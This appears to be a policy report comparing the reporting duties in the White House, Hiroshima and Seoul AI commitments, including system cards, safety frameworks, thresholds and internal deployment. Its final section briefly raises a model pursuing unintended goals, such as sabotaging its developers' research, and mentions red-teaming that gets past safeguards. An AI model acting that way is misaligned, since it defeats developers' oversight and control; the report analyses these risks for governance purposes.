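# What AI companies promised to publish: the reporting duties in the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul commitments compared

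## What are the three sets of commitments, and what kinds of report do they call for?

In 2023 and 2024 governments persuaded many of the companies that build the most advanced AI models to make public promises about safety. Three sets of these promises included a duty to publish information: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Hiroshima code of October 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. All three are voluntary. Companies have published three easily confused kinds of document under them. A system card describes one model. A safety framework sets out how a company will decide what to do with models it may not have built yet. A completed OECD questionnaire describes how an organisation manages risk in general.

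### Who made the promises

President Joe Biden's administration brokered the White House commitments with seven companies and announced them on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of that day's fact sheet in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September 2023, when the White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". On 26 July 2024, the White House announced that Apple had also signed, bringing the total to sixteen.

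The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments, on subjects including testing, cybersecurity and watermarks. In the sixth, the companies promise to publish reports on significant new models. They also say they intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The companies did not tie their promise to the term of President Biden, who left office in January 2025, though the White House pages about the commitments are now in an archive that nobody updates.

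In the same text, the Biden administration said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. Three months later, under Japan's presidency, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The third of its eleven actions concerns transparency reports. The G7 offered the code as "voluntary guidance" to organisations in general, including universities and public bodies. It published no list of companies that had accepted the code, so in late 2023 an outsider could not tell from the document who considered themselves bound by it.

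In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way of monitoring who applied the Hiroshima code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The result was the OECD questionnaire, which opened on 7 February 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD publishes the answers under each organisation's name, and the page where they appear is the closest thing the code has to a list of members. It includes OpenAI and Microsoft, but also RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in Korea.

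The governments of the UK and South Korea brokered the Seoul commitments. The UK government announced them, signed by sixteen companies, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI and six from outside North America: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

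On Friday 7 February 2025, three days before that summit opened in Paris, the UK government added more companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the final list to twenty companies. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers the same twenty.

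Ten companies have signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, has signed neither.

None of the three instruments is enforceable, because no regulator oversees them and none of the texts contains a penalty. A signatory that publishes nothing risks little beyond its reputation. The closest thing to a sanction is in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire may appear, with their logos, on a branded OECD page, and the OECD may remove any organisation found to have acted inconsistently with its answers.

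### Three kinds of document

A system card is a document in which a developer describes one model's abilities, limits and safety test results. Some companies call it a "model card", and the governments' 2023 texts call it a "report" or "transparency report". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports gains over the previous Sonnet model in agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out over many steps with some independence. It also states that Sonnet 5 is less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models. It rates the model's alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, which is useful information for both critics and customers deciding whether to upgrade.

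The unit of reporting is the model, which need not be the same as the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Much of the safety evidence in system cards comes from red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's weaknesses by trying to break its safeguards or make it behave dangerously. The testers may be the company's own staff or outside specialists. All three sets of commitments mention red-teaming.

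A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it will do as a model nears that level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that governments commissioned, describes frameworks as covering the tests and safeguards that developers "intend to implement as their models become more capable". Because a framework states intentions, readers have to wait for a sufficiently capable model to see whether the company does what it wrote. A system card records tests already done, so readers can ask whether the record is accurate without waiting for a later model.

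Most frameworks depend on a threshold, a point the company sets in advance at which it would judge a model's risk intolerable unless it could reduce that risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted at length in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for example. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. If tests show that a model has reached this threshold, OpenAI's policy is to hold back release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The upper threshold, "Critical", covers among other things a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it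 plans to release the model. An outsider can follow how the framework connects harms, tests and decisions, but the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave OpenAI considerable discretion in judging its own models.

A few companies had adopted safety frameworks before the UK and South Korea got sixteen to promise them in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic adopted the first version of its framework on 19 September 2023, eight months before the summit. So the existence of a framework is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments caused it, at least for the companies that moved early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, so anyone who wants to hold a company to its framework has to establish which version was in force when the company made the decision in question.

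The answered OECD questionnaire is the broadest of the three kinds of report, since it covers an organisation's practices as a whole. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), one of the first, says that the company uses both human and automated red-teaming to test whether a model is fit to leave development, and gives GPT-4o as an example. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, tested successive versions of the model over several months before launch. The report refers readers to the GPT-4o system card for details. Questionnaire answers typically describe a company's testing routine in this way, and readers must look in other documents for what the tests found.

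A company can commit to certain tests in its framework, report a particular model's results on those tests in the system card, and describe its routine in the questionnaire. For instance, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card presents risk tests in the areas set out in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company publishes a card or an addendum with each model release.

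However, only the questionnaire belongs to a single set of commitments. System cards respond to both the sixth White House commitment and the third Hiroshima action, and in their preamble the Seoul signatories also reaffirmed the practice of reporting on models. Safety frameworks are the main document that the Seoul commitments call for, but a company could also cite one as its response to the fifth Hiroshima action, on disclosing risk management policies.

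### Why governments wanted publication

At the start of the sixth White House commitment, the companies that signed it acknowledged that people should understand the known abilities and limits of the AI systems they use. Somebody who relies on a model to summarise contracts, for example, needs to know whether it tends to miss clauses, and the developer is usually the first to find out. The G7 extended the point to deployers, meaning businesses that use a developer's model, and asked for reports clear enough for both users and deployers to interpret the model's output.

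Governments also wanted to give outsiders a standard to hold companies to. The G7 gave accountability as a purpose of public reporting, and the Seoul signatories agreed to publish their frameworks to show how they had kept their other promises. Once a company has published a threshold, a critic who objects to the release of a risky model can appeal to the company's own view of what is acceptable, not only to the critic's. This works only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed the threshold, which seems to be why the Seoul text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

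Governments could also get promises to publish at the time without passing laws or creating a new agency. The Biden administration wrote in July 2023 that managing the risks of AI would require new laws and enforcement, and the G7 asked organisations to follow its code while governments worked out more lasting rules.

The two readers governments had in mind need different documents. A user needs a short, plain account of what a model does badly. Someone trying to hold the company to its word needs to know how it ran its tests and what would have counted as failing, but some of that detail could help a person who wants to misuse the model. None of the three texts specifies which reader comes first. This ambiguity has had practical effects. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) studied the first round of OECD questionnaires for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and found uncertainty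 about the questionnaires' purpose, audience and use.

### Five questions for comparing the duties

"Transparency" can mean almost anything from a press release to an audit, so comparing the three instruments requires breaking the duty to report into parts. This report uses five questions to do that.

1. What must a company disclose? The answer may be test results for a named model, a policy for future models or a description of general practice. A company can be generous with one of these and silent on another.

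2. To whom? Some information is for the public and some only for governments, other companies or selected experts. A company may have kept a promise of the second sort without the public ever seeing a sign of it.

3. When? Every reporting duty needs a trigger, the event that makes a report due, such as the public release of a model or a fixed date. The choice has consequences. If public release is the trigger, a company that uses a powerful model only inside its own offices owes no report on it.

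4. What may the company withhold? Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model could help to make a weapon would itself be dangerous. But the company normally decides for itself what falls under an exception, and a reader cannot easily distinguish a justified omission from a convenient one.

5. Who checks? This can mean confirming that a report exists and is complete, or finding out whether its contents are true. OECD staff do the first for the questionnaire: under the rules of the pilot for version 2.0, they confirm that every question has an answer and that the links work, and they do not assess the substance. On the White House commitments, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story from the day of the announcement, mentioned third-party oversight. The companies did promise to draw on independent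 experts in red-teaming their models. They did not give anyone outside the company the job of testing the reports they would then publish.

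## What did each text ask companies to disclose?

The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code mostly concern findings about models that companies have already built, such as their weaknesses and safety test results. Under the Seoul commitments, companies mainly promised to publish rules for future decisions, above all about when a model would be too dangerous to release. The strength of each promise depends on small differences in wording, such as whether companies "commit" to publish something or only "should" do so.

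### Findings about a model

In the heading of the sixth White House commitment, companies promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, and to discuss risks to society such as bias. In the paragraph below it, they "commit to publish reports" on significant new models. These reports "should include" the safety evaluations the company conducted, significant limitations, the model's effects on societal risks, and the results of the adversarial testing (roughly, red-teaming) that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

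Limitations and societal risks appear in both the heading and the paragraph, but safety evaluations and adversarial test results appear only in the paragraph, after the word "should". That sentence may define the reports that companies committed to publish, in which case a report without test results breaks the promise. Or companies may have promised only to publish a report, and the list is advice on what to include.

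Outside researchers have tended towards the stricter reading. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a pledge to release reports that include the four items, and omits the word "should". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the sixth commitment into seven equally weighted yes-or-no items. The stricter reading is probably closer to what the Biden administration wanted. But a company that left out its red-teaming results could still claim to have kept its commitment, and the text would not settle the dispute.

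The companies used firmer language about their methods than about their findings. In the first White House commitment, on red-teaming, they "commit to publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports. Taken literally, they promised to describe how they test, but publishing what they find is only advisable. Wang and colleagues found this gap at Amazon. Its technical report on the Nova models mentioned internal and external red-teaming, by people and by automated tools, but left out the results. The researchers gave Amazon no credit for reporting on adversarial testing.

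The broadest statement about results is in the preamble, where the administration wrote that companies have a duty to test their systems, submit them to external testing, assess biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, and make the results of those assessments public. But the preamble comes before the list of what companies promised, and no numbered commitment repeats this sentence in full. A critic can cite it as evidence of what the administration hoped for, but not as a promise by OpenAI or Meta.

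The third Hiroshima action follows the White House wording closely, with some additions. The G7 asked for transparency reports with "meaningful information" on all significant new releases, and suggested that they include:

- details of the company's evaluations of risks to safety, security, society and human rights
- the model's abilities and its significant limitations
- a discussion and assessment of its effects on safety and society, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy
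- the results of red-teaming that tested whether the model was fit to leave development.

Human rights are the largest addition. A developer that took this item seriously might have to consider, for instance, whether a government could use its model to track dissidents, which the White House reporting clause does not cover. The G7 also asked for "details" of evaluations, a request that is harder to meet by saying only that tests took place.

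But the G7 made these requests in softer language. It wrote that reports should include the items "for example", so an organisation could omit one and still claim to follow the code. The list also applies to instructions for use and technical documentation, which lets an organisation argue that its red-teaming results belong in a technical file and not in the public report. Elsewhere in the code, the G7 wrote that organisations "commit" to actions such as paying attention to particular risks when they test and investing in safety research, but it did not use the word in either action on public reporting. This may be an accident of drafting, since the whole code is voluntary guidance.

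The Seoul signatories addressed reports on individual models in a single clause. In AGORA's copy of the text, they "affirm their commitment" to a list of existing good practices, including publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The wording matches the heading of the sixth White House commitment but omits the final part, on societal risks. The signatories affirmed research on those risks as a separate practice. They also affirmed red-teaming but did not mention publishing its results.

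Half of the Seoul signatories never signed the White House commitments. For those that did not also choose to follow the Hiroshima code, this clause was the most specific promise they made in any of the three texts about reporting on a particular model, and a good product page would probably be enough to meet it.

### Rules for future decisions

The G7's Hiroshima code covers organisations' policies as well as finished models. Its fifth action asked organisations to disclose their governance and risk management policies, including how they identify, assess, prevent and address risks. It also asked for privacy policies covering personal data, users' prompts and the output of AI systems.

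A policy of this kind does not have to commit a company to any particular decision. For example, a company could disclose that a committee reviews every model before release without saying what would lead the committee to reject one.

The Seoul signatories went further and promised to explain what would make them refuse. Six paragraphs of the text, numbered I to VI, describe what their safety frameworks cover. The main new material is in paragraphs II and IV.

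In paragraph II, the companies promise to set thresholds for severe risks, assess whether a model has crossed one, and monitor how close it is to doing so.

In paragraph IV, the companies promise to set out "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold. These must allow further development and deployment only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below it, the companies commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

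In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, taking into account what it can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work (I). They promise to explain how they will choose and apply steps to reduce risk, which might include changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (III). They also promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to give staff the roles, responsibilities and resources to carry these commitments out (VI).

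Under paragraph II, companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. Readers need both to judge a threshold. The examples may be the most useful part, since a phrase such as "severe cyber harm" is hard to apply until somebody describes a case. The signatories wrote only "should", so a company that ignored this advice and published thresholds without explanation or examples could still keep its promise.

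A note at the end of the text also lets signatories base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. One company could therefore set its threshold at the point where a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and another at a certain estimated chance of mass casualties once safeguards are in place. Both thresholds would be allowed, but an outsider would struggle to tell which was stricter.

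The Seoul commitments do not list the severe risks that a framework must cover, so each signatory could decide for itself which risks were severe. In the White House commitments, companies promised that their red-teaming would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the effects of connecting models to tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as discrimination. The G7 used a similar list and added nuclear weapons, threats to democratic values, and chains of events that could affect an entire city. These two lists cover what companies test for and do not oblige them to publish a result for each risk, but a reader can at least look for those risks in what a company publishes.

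This looseness arose partly because governments asked companies for thresholds before anybody knew how to set them well. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published eighteen months after the Seoul summit, reported that there were still no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking a model's capabilities to those levels. That seems a reason to want more explanation from each company, since readers had no accepted method for checking the number or phrase it chose as a threshold.

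Two further promises have no close equivalent in the earlier texts. One, in paragraph VIII, is to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of the company's models, the adequacy of its framework and whether it follows that framework. The words "if at all" mean that a company could answer "not at all" and still keep the promise, though readers would then know that none of these groups took part.

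The signatories also promised to explain any changes to their approach in public updates. A company can still raise a threshold as one of its models approaches it, but it has to explain why publicly.

### The three texts side by side

In the table below, "promised" means companies used "commit", "will" or equally firm wording, or the item appears in the heading of a White House commitment. "Encouraged" covers weaker wording, such as "should", "are expected to" and "for example". Every request in the Hiroshima column is marked "encouraged" because the code is only guidance. "Absent" means the text contains no clear request for the item. The numbers refer to White House commitments, Hiroshima actions or Seoul paragraphs. The table leaves out exceptions, which could excuse a company from publishing some of what it promised.

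| Item of information | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Promised (6) | Encouraged (3) | Promised (opening) |
| Its limitations | Promised (6) | Encouraged (3) | Promised (opening) |
| Suitable and unsuitable uses | Promised (6) | Encouraged (3) | Promised (opening) |
| Risks to society, such as bias | Promised (6) | Encouraged (3) | Absent |
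| Risks to human rights | Absent | Encouraged (3) | Absent |
| Safety evaluations of the model | Encouraged (6) | Encouraged (3) | Absent |
| Results of red-teaming | Encouraged (6) | Encouraged (3) | Absent |
| How the company tests its models | Promised (1) | Encouraged (3, 5) | Promised (I, VII) |
| Who is responsible for managing risk | Absent | Encouraged (5) | Promised (VI, VII) |
| Privacy policies | Absent | Encouraged (5) | Absent |
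| How the company will reduce risks | Absent | Encouraged (5) | Promised (III) |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Absent | Absent | Promised (II) |
| How it chose them, with examples | Absent | Absent | Encouraged (II) |
| What it will do if a model crosses one | Absent | Absent | Promised (IV) |
| The role of outsiders in assessing risk | Absent | Absent | Promised (VIII) |
| Reasons for changing its approach | Absent | Absent | Promised (opening) |

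Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison in February 2024, before the Seoul summit. They checked six government policies against a list of 100 things that a developer could disclose about a model. They found 7 in the White House commitments and 12 in the Hiroshima code, including the same 7. The code's other five items are a description of mitigations, notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system, a policy on protecting users' data, and two kinds of documentation for businesses that build on the model.

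One person judged each policy, and the researchers chose to score cautiously. A more generous reader might also give the White House commitments credit for mitigations, since companies promised to disclose their "safety procedures". That would raise the score from 7 to 8, which is still a small part of what a developer could reveal.

### Test results and pass marks

The White House and Hiroshima texts both refer to red-teaming as a way to judge whether a model is fit for release, which implies that companies have some standard of fitness. Neither text asks companies to state that standard. Suppose a company reports that testers got past a model's safeguards on weapons questions in 4 of 100 attempts. Readers learn something about the model, but not whether the company considered 4 a comfortable pass or a narrow one, or whether it would have released the model at 40.

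A safety framework could supply the missing pass mark. The company might have written a year earlier that it would not release a model if testers succeeded more than once in 100 attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rules like this "if-then commitments". A reader who has both documents can see that the company has broken its own rule.

A framework alone is just as incomplete, because its readers would know the limit of one success in 100 but not whether the latest model had scored 0 or 4.

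The Seoul signatories may also have promised to publish such scores, depending on how one reads paragraph VII, in which they agree to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the first six paragraphs. Implementing paragraph II involves checking models against thresholds, so a strict reading would require companies to publish the outcome of each check. On that reading, the two "absent" marks for Seoul on test results are too harsh. But a company could argue that describing how it carries out the checks is transparent enough.

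The UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gives some support to the company's side. The government described the frameworks in terms of what companies would do in future: how they would measure risks, when they would find a risk intolerable and how they would keep models below their thresholds. It did not mention results for particular models.

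However, the signatories meant their frameworks to "demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development, and a statement of intentions cannot do that by itself. The stricter reading therefore fits the purpose of the commitments better, even if companies can defend the narrower one more easily.

The UK government also wrote that the Seoul commitments built on the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code. Perhaps it expected system cards to give the results and frameworks to give the rules. But nobody asked companies to connect the two, for instance by stating in each system card which threshold a test related to and how far below it the model fell.

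### What no government asked for

None of the three texts contains a template, so a company may put its information in one document or several, under any headings and in any order. The G7 seems to have recognised this problem, because its tenth Hiroshima action encouraged organisations to help develop international standards for public reporting, among other things. In the meantime, researchers created their own format for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a study that scores developers on their openness. They compiled each developer's disclosures into a report and asked the developer to validate it. They offered these reports as "rudimentary forms" of those the White House and the G7 had called for.

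The texts also don't name specific tests, so companies choose their own. They need to report only the evaluations they have "conducted", the word used in both the White House and Hiroshima texts. A company that never tested whether a model could assist with cyberattacks has no result to publish, and it doesn't have to disclose that it didn't run the test.

Even when two companies use the same test, readers need to know how each one ran it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. Google compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 on this test, but used a more elaborate prompting method for Gemini than the one used for GPT-4's score. Other researchers had found that using a different software version of the test could change which of two models scored higher. Under the three texts, a company can publish a score without disclosing its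 prompting method or the software version it used.

The governments did not ask companies to disclose how they make their models. Bommasani and colleagues list 32 items on what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy, and found none of them in the White House commitments or the Hiroshima code. The G7 came closest in the eleventh Hiroshima action, where it mentioned "transparency" as one measure that could be appropriate for managing training data. The Seoul signatories did not mention training data.

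Finally, there is no minimum level of detail. A company could cover everything in the sixth White House commitment with one sentence, such as this invented one:

> Our new model can write, translate and summarise text, but it sometimes makes factual errors and reflects social biases, so we recommend it for office work and not for medical decisions. It performed acceptably in our safety evaluations and adversarial testing.

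This sentence covers capabilities, limitations, good and bad uses, societal risks, safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, but it would be true of almost any language model a large company has released since 2023. Readers do not learn what the tests were, who ran them, how the model failed or what "acceptably" means. The company could easily write a ten-page report with no more information than this.

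Wang and colleagues would not have given this sentence full credit. They required limitations to be specific to the model, since errors and biases are common to AI systems in general. They also required safety evaluations to cover severe dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or threats to child safety, as well as toxicity and bias. But they had to supply these criteria themselves. On other items they could find little in the wording to justify a strict standard, and Adobe earned its point for reporting capabilities with a press release about its image generator, Firefly Image 3.

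The vagueness also made scoring difficult. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each of sixteen companies had met each of thirty items drawn from all eight White House commitments. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%, and blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording. In their view, none of the commitments specifies what counts as satisfactory conduct.

Leaving the wording loose was defensible, but much more so for the choice of tests than for the minimum detail companies should report. The White House text calls the evaluation of AI models "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a test that a government had chosen in July 2023 would have been out of date within a year or two. Wang and colleagues argue that governments can stay flexible and still specify a goal and what evidence would be enough, if necessary in an appendix. Governments could also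 have asked companies to name every test they ran, describe the method and give the score, while leaving them free to choose the tests.

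## Who was to be told, when, and what could be withheld?

Under the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code, a report on a model is due when the company releases it, so a model that stays inside the company can go unreported. The Seoul signatories instead promised to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. The public was the main audience in all three cases, but each company could withhold some information at its own discretion.

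### The public, customers and governments

The sixth White House commitment is a promise to the public, and especially to the people who use a model. In the second, the companies promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. That gave governments a separate source of information, but the companies did not promise them a fuller version of the public report.

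The G7 asked developers to inform deployers as well as users. A hospital that builds a booking assistant on another company's model, for instance, needs technical detail that its patients don't. In the fourth Hiroshima action, the G7 also asked developers to share evaluation reports and information about risks with other developers, governments, civil society and academics. Developers should share this material with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide which authorities are relevant.

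In paragraph VII, the Seoul signatories agreed to two levels of disclosure. They are to provide "public transparency" about how they carry out their promises on risk, and they should give "trusted actors" the more detailed information that they cannot publish. The text's one example of a trusted actor is a company's home government, meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters, or a body which that government appoints. OpenAI would therefore give this information to the United States, Mistral to France and Zhipu to China. A British business that relies on Zhipu's models has no assurance that anyone in Britain will see it.

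Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether companies use this second level. In August 2026 the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The framework is not part of the Seoul commitments, but if the public cannot read the rules for testing, it is unlikely to learn what a company told its home government in confidence.

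### Telling people before a model exists

In paragraph I of the Seoul text, the companies promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". Combined with paragraph VII, this suggests that they should tell somebody about a model before they finish making it. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed eight kinds of information to share and considered the case for and against publishing each.

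| Information | Benefit of sharing it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| When training will start and end | Testers, schools and job centres can prepare | Rivals may change their own release plans |
| How much computing power it will use | Helps others to predict the model's abilities | Rivals learn about costs |
| What is in the training data | Shows, for example, whether the model will learn from biological sequences | Companies treat their data as a commercial secret |
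| Expected abilities, and whether the model will approach a threshold | Governments can prepare for new risks | Rivals learn about performance |
| How the company will watch for risks during training | Reassures people that it is looking out for surprises | May reveal weaknesses to attackers |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Shows who is responsible for the training | May attract attacks and reveal costs |
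| Security measures | Governments can see where a company needs help | May reveal weaknesses to attackers |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Others can later check whether the tests went ahead as planned | Very little |

The proposal is most definite about security. Belfield suggests that a company tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which level it has reached on a five-level scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. The case for naming testers publicly is also clear, since companies often name them in their system cards after training. For training dates, computing power and data, Belfield describes the benefits and drawbacks and says they must be weighed, but does not weigh them. The proposal is therefore more useful as a list of what to share than as a rule for deciding who should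 receive it.

Its best feature is that outsiders could check some items against each other. A model's abilities depend roughly on how much data and computing power are used to train it and for how long. If a company forecast modest abilities from the largest training run in history, people would have good reason to question the forecast. They could also compare the forecast with the system card once it appeared. If a company had promised outside testers eight weeks with the model but gave them only five days, for example, it would have to explain why.

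Belfield argues that none of this would be much of a burden, because companies already have the information. That seems right for dates and computing power. Predicting a model's abilities is harder, as Belfield accepts, because models sometimes surprise their developers during training. The words "as appropriate" also mean that no signatory is clearly required to report to anybody at this stage.

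### When a report falls due

Under the White House commitments, companies agreed to report on each "significant" public release of a model within the commitments' scope. The White House did not define "significant". It defined the scope, but changed that definition two months later.

The July 2023 commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models stronger than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and any others then released. In September eight more companies signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covered models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". The change made sense for new signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, because they might never build the world's most powerful model and so might never have owed a report under the July wording.

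The July wording is also hard to apply, because "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day of each new release. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments did not cover systems no more capable than GPT-4. If GPT-4 is still the benchmark, nearly every major model released in 2026 is within scope. If the benchmark moves as models improve, a company must report only when its new model surpasses all its rivals' models, so the company in second place can keep releasing models without reporting on them. A moving benchmark is probably the more natural reading of "current industry frontier", but it would exempt most releases.

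It is also unclear which wording now applies to the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues write that the White House modified the scope of the commitments in September, which might suggest that the new wording applies to all the companies. But OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July version on the company's website.

The G7 set a simpler trigger by asking for transparency reports on "all new significant releases" of advanced AI systems, without comparing a new model to the best earlier ones. It did not specify public releases, so a release to a few business customers might count. The G7 also asked organisations to keep their reports up to date, which neither of the other texts requires for reports on models. Updates are valuable because a company can change a model's behaviour or connect it to new tools after launch, and the original report may then mislead people.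 The code sets no timetable for updates, although the OECD later asked organisations to renew their questionnaire answers yearly.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The four companies that joined late, on 7 February, had three days to publish theirs.

After the summit, a Seoul signatory that has published its framework must publish an update only if it changes its approach. The text, in AGORA's copy, doesn't specify how soon the update must follow the change, and it sets no date or interval for the transparency promised in paragraph VII. A company that never revised its framework could argue that it had nothing further to publish.

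### One company and three models

Suppose Alder, an invented company, has accepted all three sets of commitments and published its safety framework on time. In March it releases model A, which is better than Alder's previous models but weaker than a rival's. In June it finishes model B, which is stronger than anything on the market, and uses it only inside the firm, to write code and run experiments. In September it releases model C, which is weaker than B but stronger than any model Alder or its rivals have released.

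The table shows what Alder owes for each model, assuming that both releases are "significant" and that the July benchmark moves over time. It includes both versions of the White House text because Alder's duties depend on which one it signed.

| Text | Model A (released, weaker than a rival's) | Model B (strongest, internal only) | Model C (released, weaker than B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | No report | No report | Report due |
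| White House, September 2023 | Report due | No report | No report, on a literal reading |
| Hiroshima code | Report encouraged | No public report, but sharing with authorities encouraged | Report encouraged |
| Seoul commitments | Probably nothing new | Check against thresholds, but unclear whether Alder must publish the result | Public account of abilities, limits and uses |

The July wording doesn't cover Model A because a rival has a more advanced model. The Seoul commitments probably don't cover it either, since they apply only to models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. But Alder's customers might use A every day, and they would need to know its weaknesses just as much as if it were the best model.

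Alder has no clear duty to tell the public anything about model B, the most powerful of the three. Under the third White House commitment, it must protect B's weights from theft, but it does not have to tell anyone that B exists. The G7 asked organisations to apply its code at every stage of a system's life, so Alder might share its evaluations of B with a public authority if it thought this appropriate. The Seoul signatories must assess risks and check thresholds both before and after release. But Alder would have to publish the outcome for B only on the stricter reading of paragraph VII, and even then it could look for an exception.

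Model C falls outside the September scope, which compares a new model with the most advanced one the company has "produced", released or not. Because Alder has already produced B, it can launch C without a report, even though C would be the best model on the market. The White House almost certainly did not intend this. It probably assumed that companies would release their best models soon after building them.

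### Is release the right trigger?

The assumption that companies would release their most capable models had become doubtful by late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some evidence was already public, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, duties triggered by release would no longer produce reports on the companies' most capable models.

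Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from only some dangers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the research organisation METR, argues that testing before release works well for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger others before anyone outside the company uses it. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging their research. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

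Internal models may also have fewer restrictions than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them read private code or start training runs. Readers might learn little about the internal version's risks from a system card for the public version, even if both came from the same underlying model.

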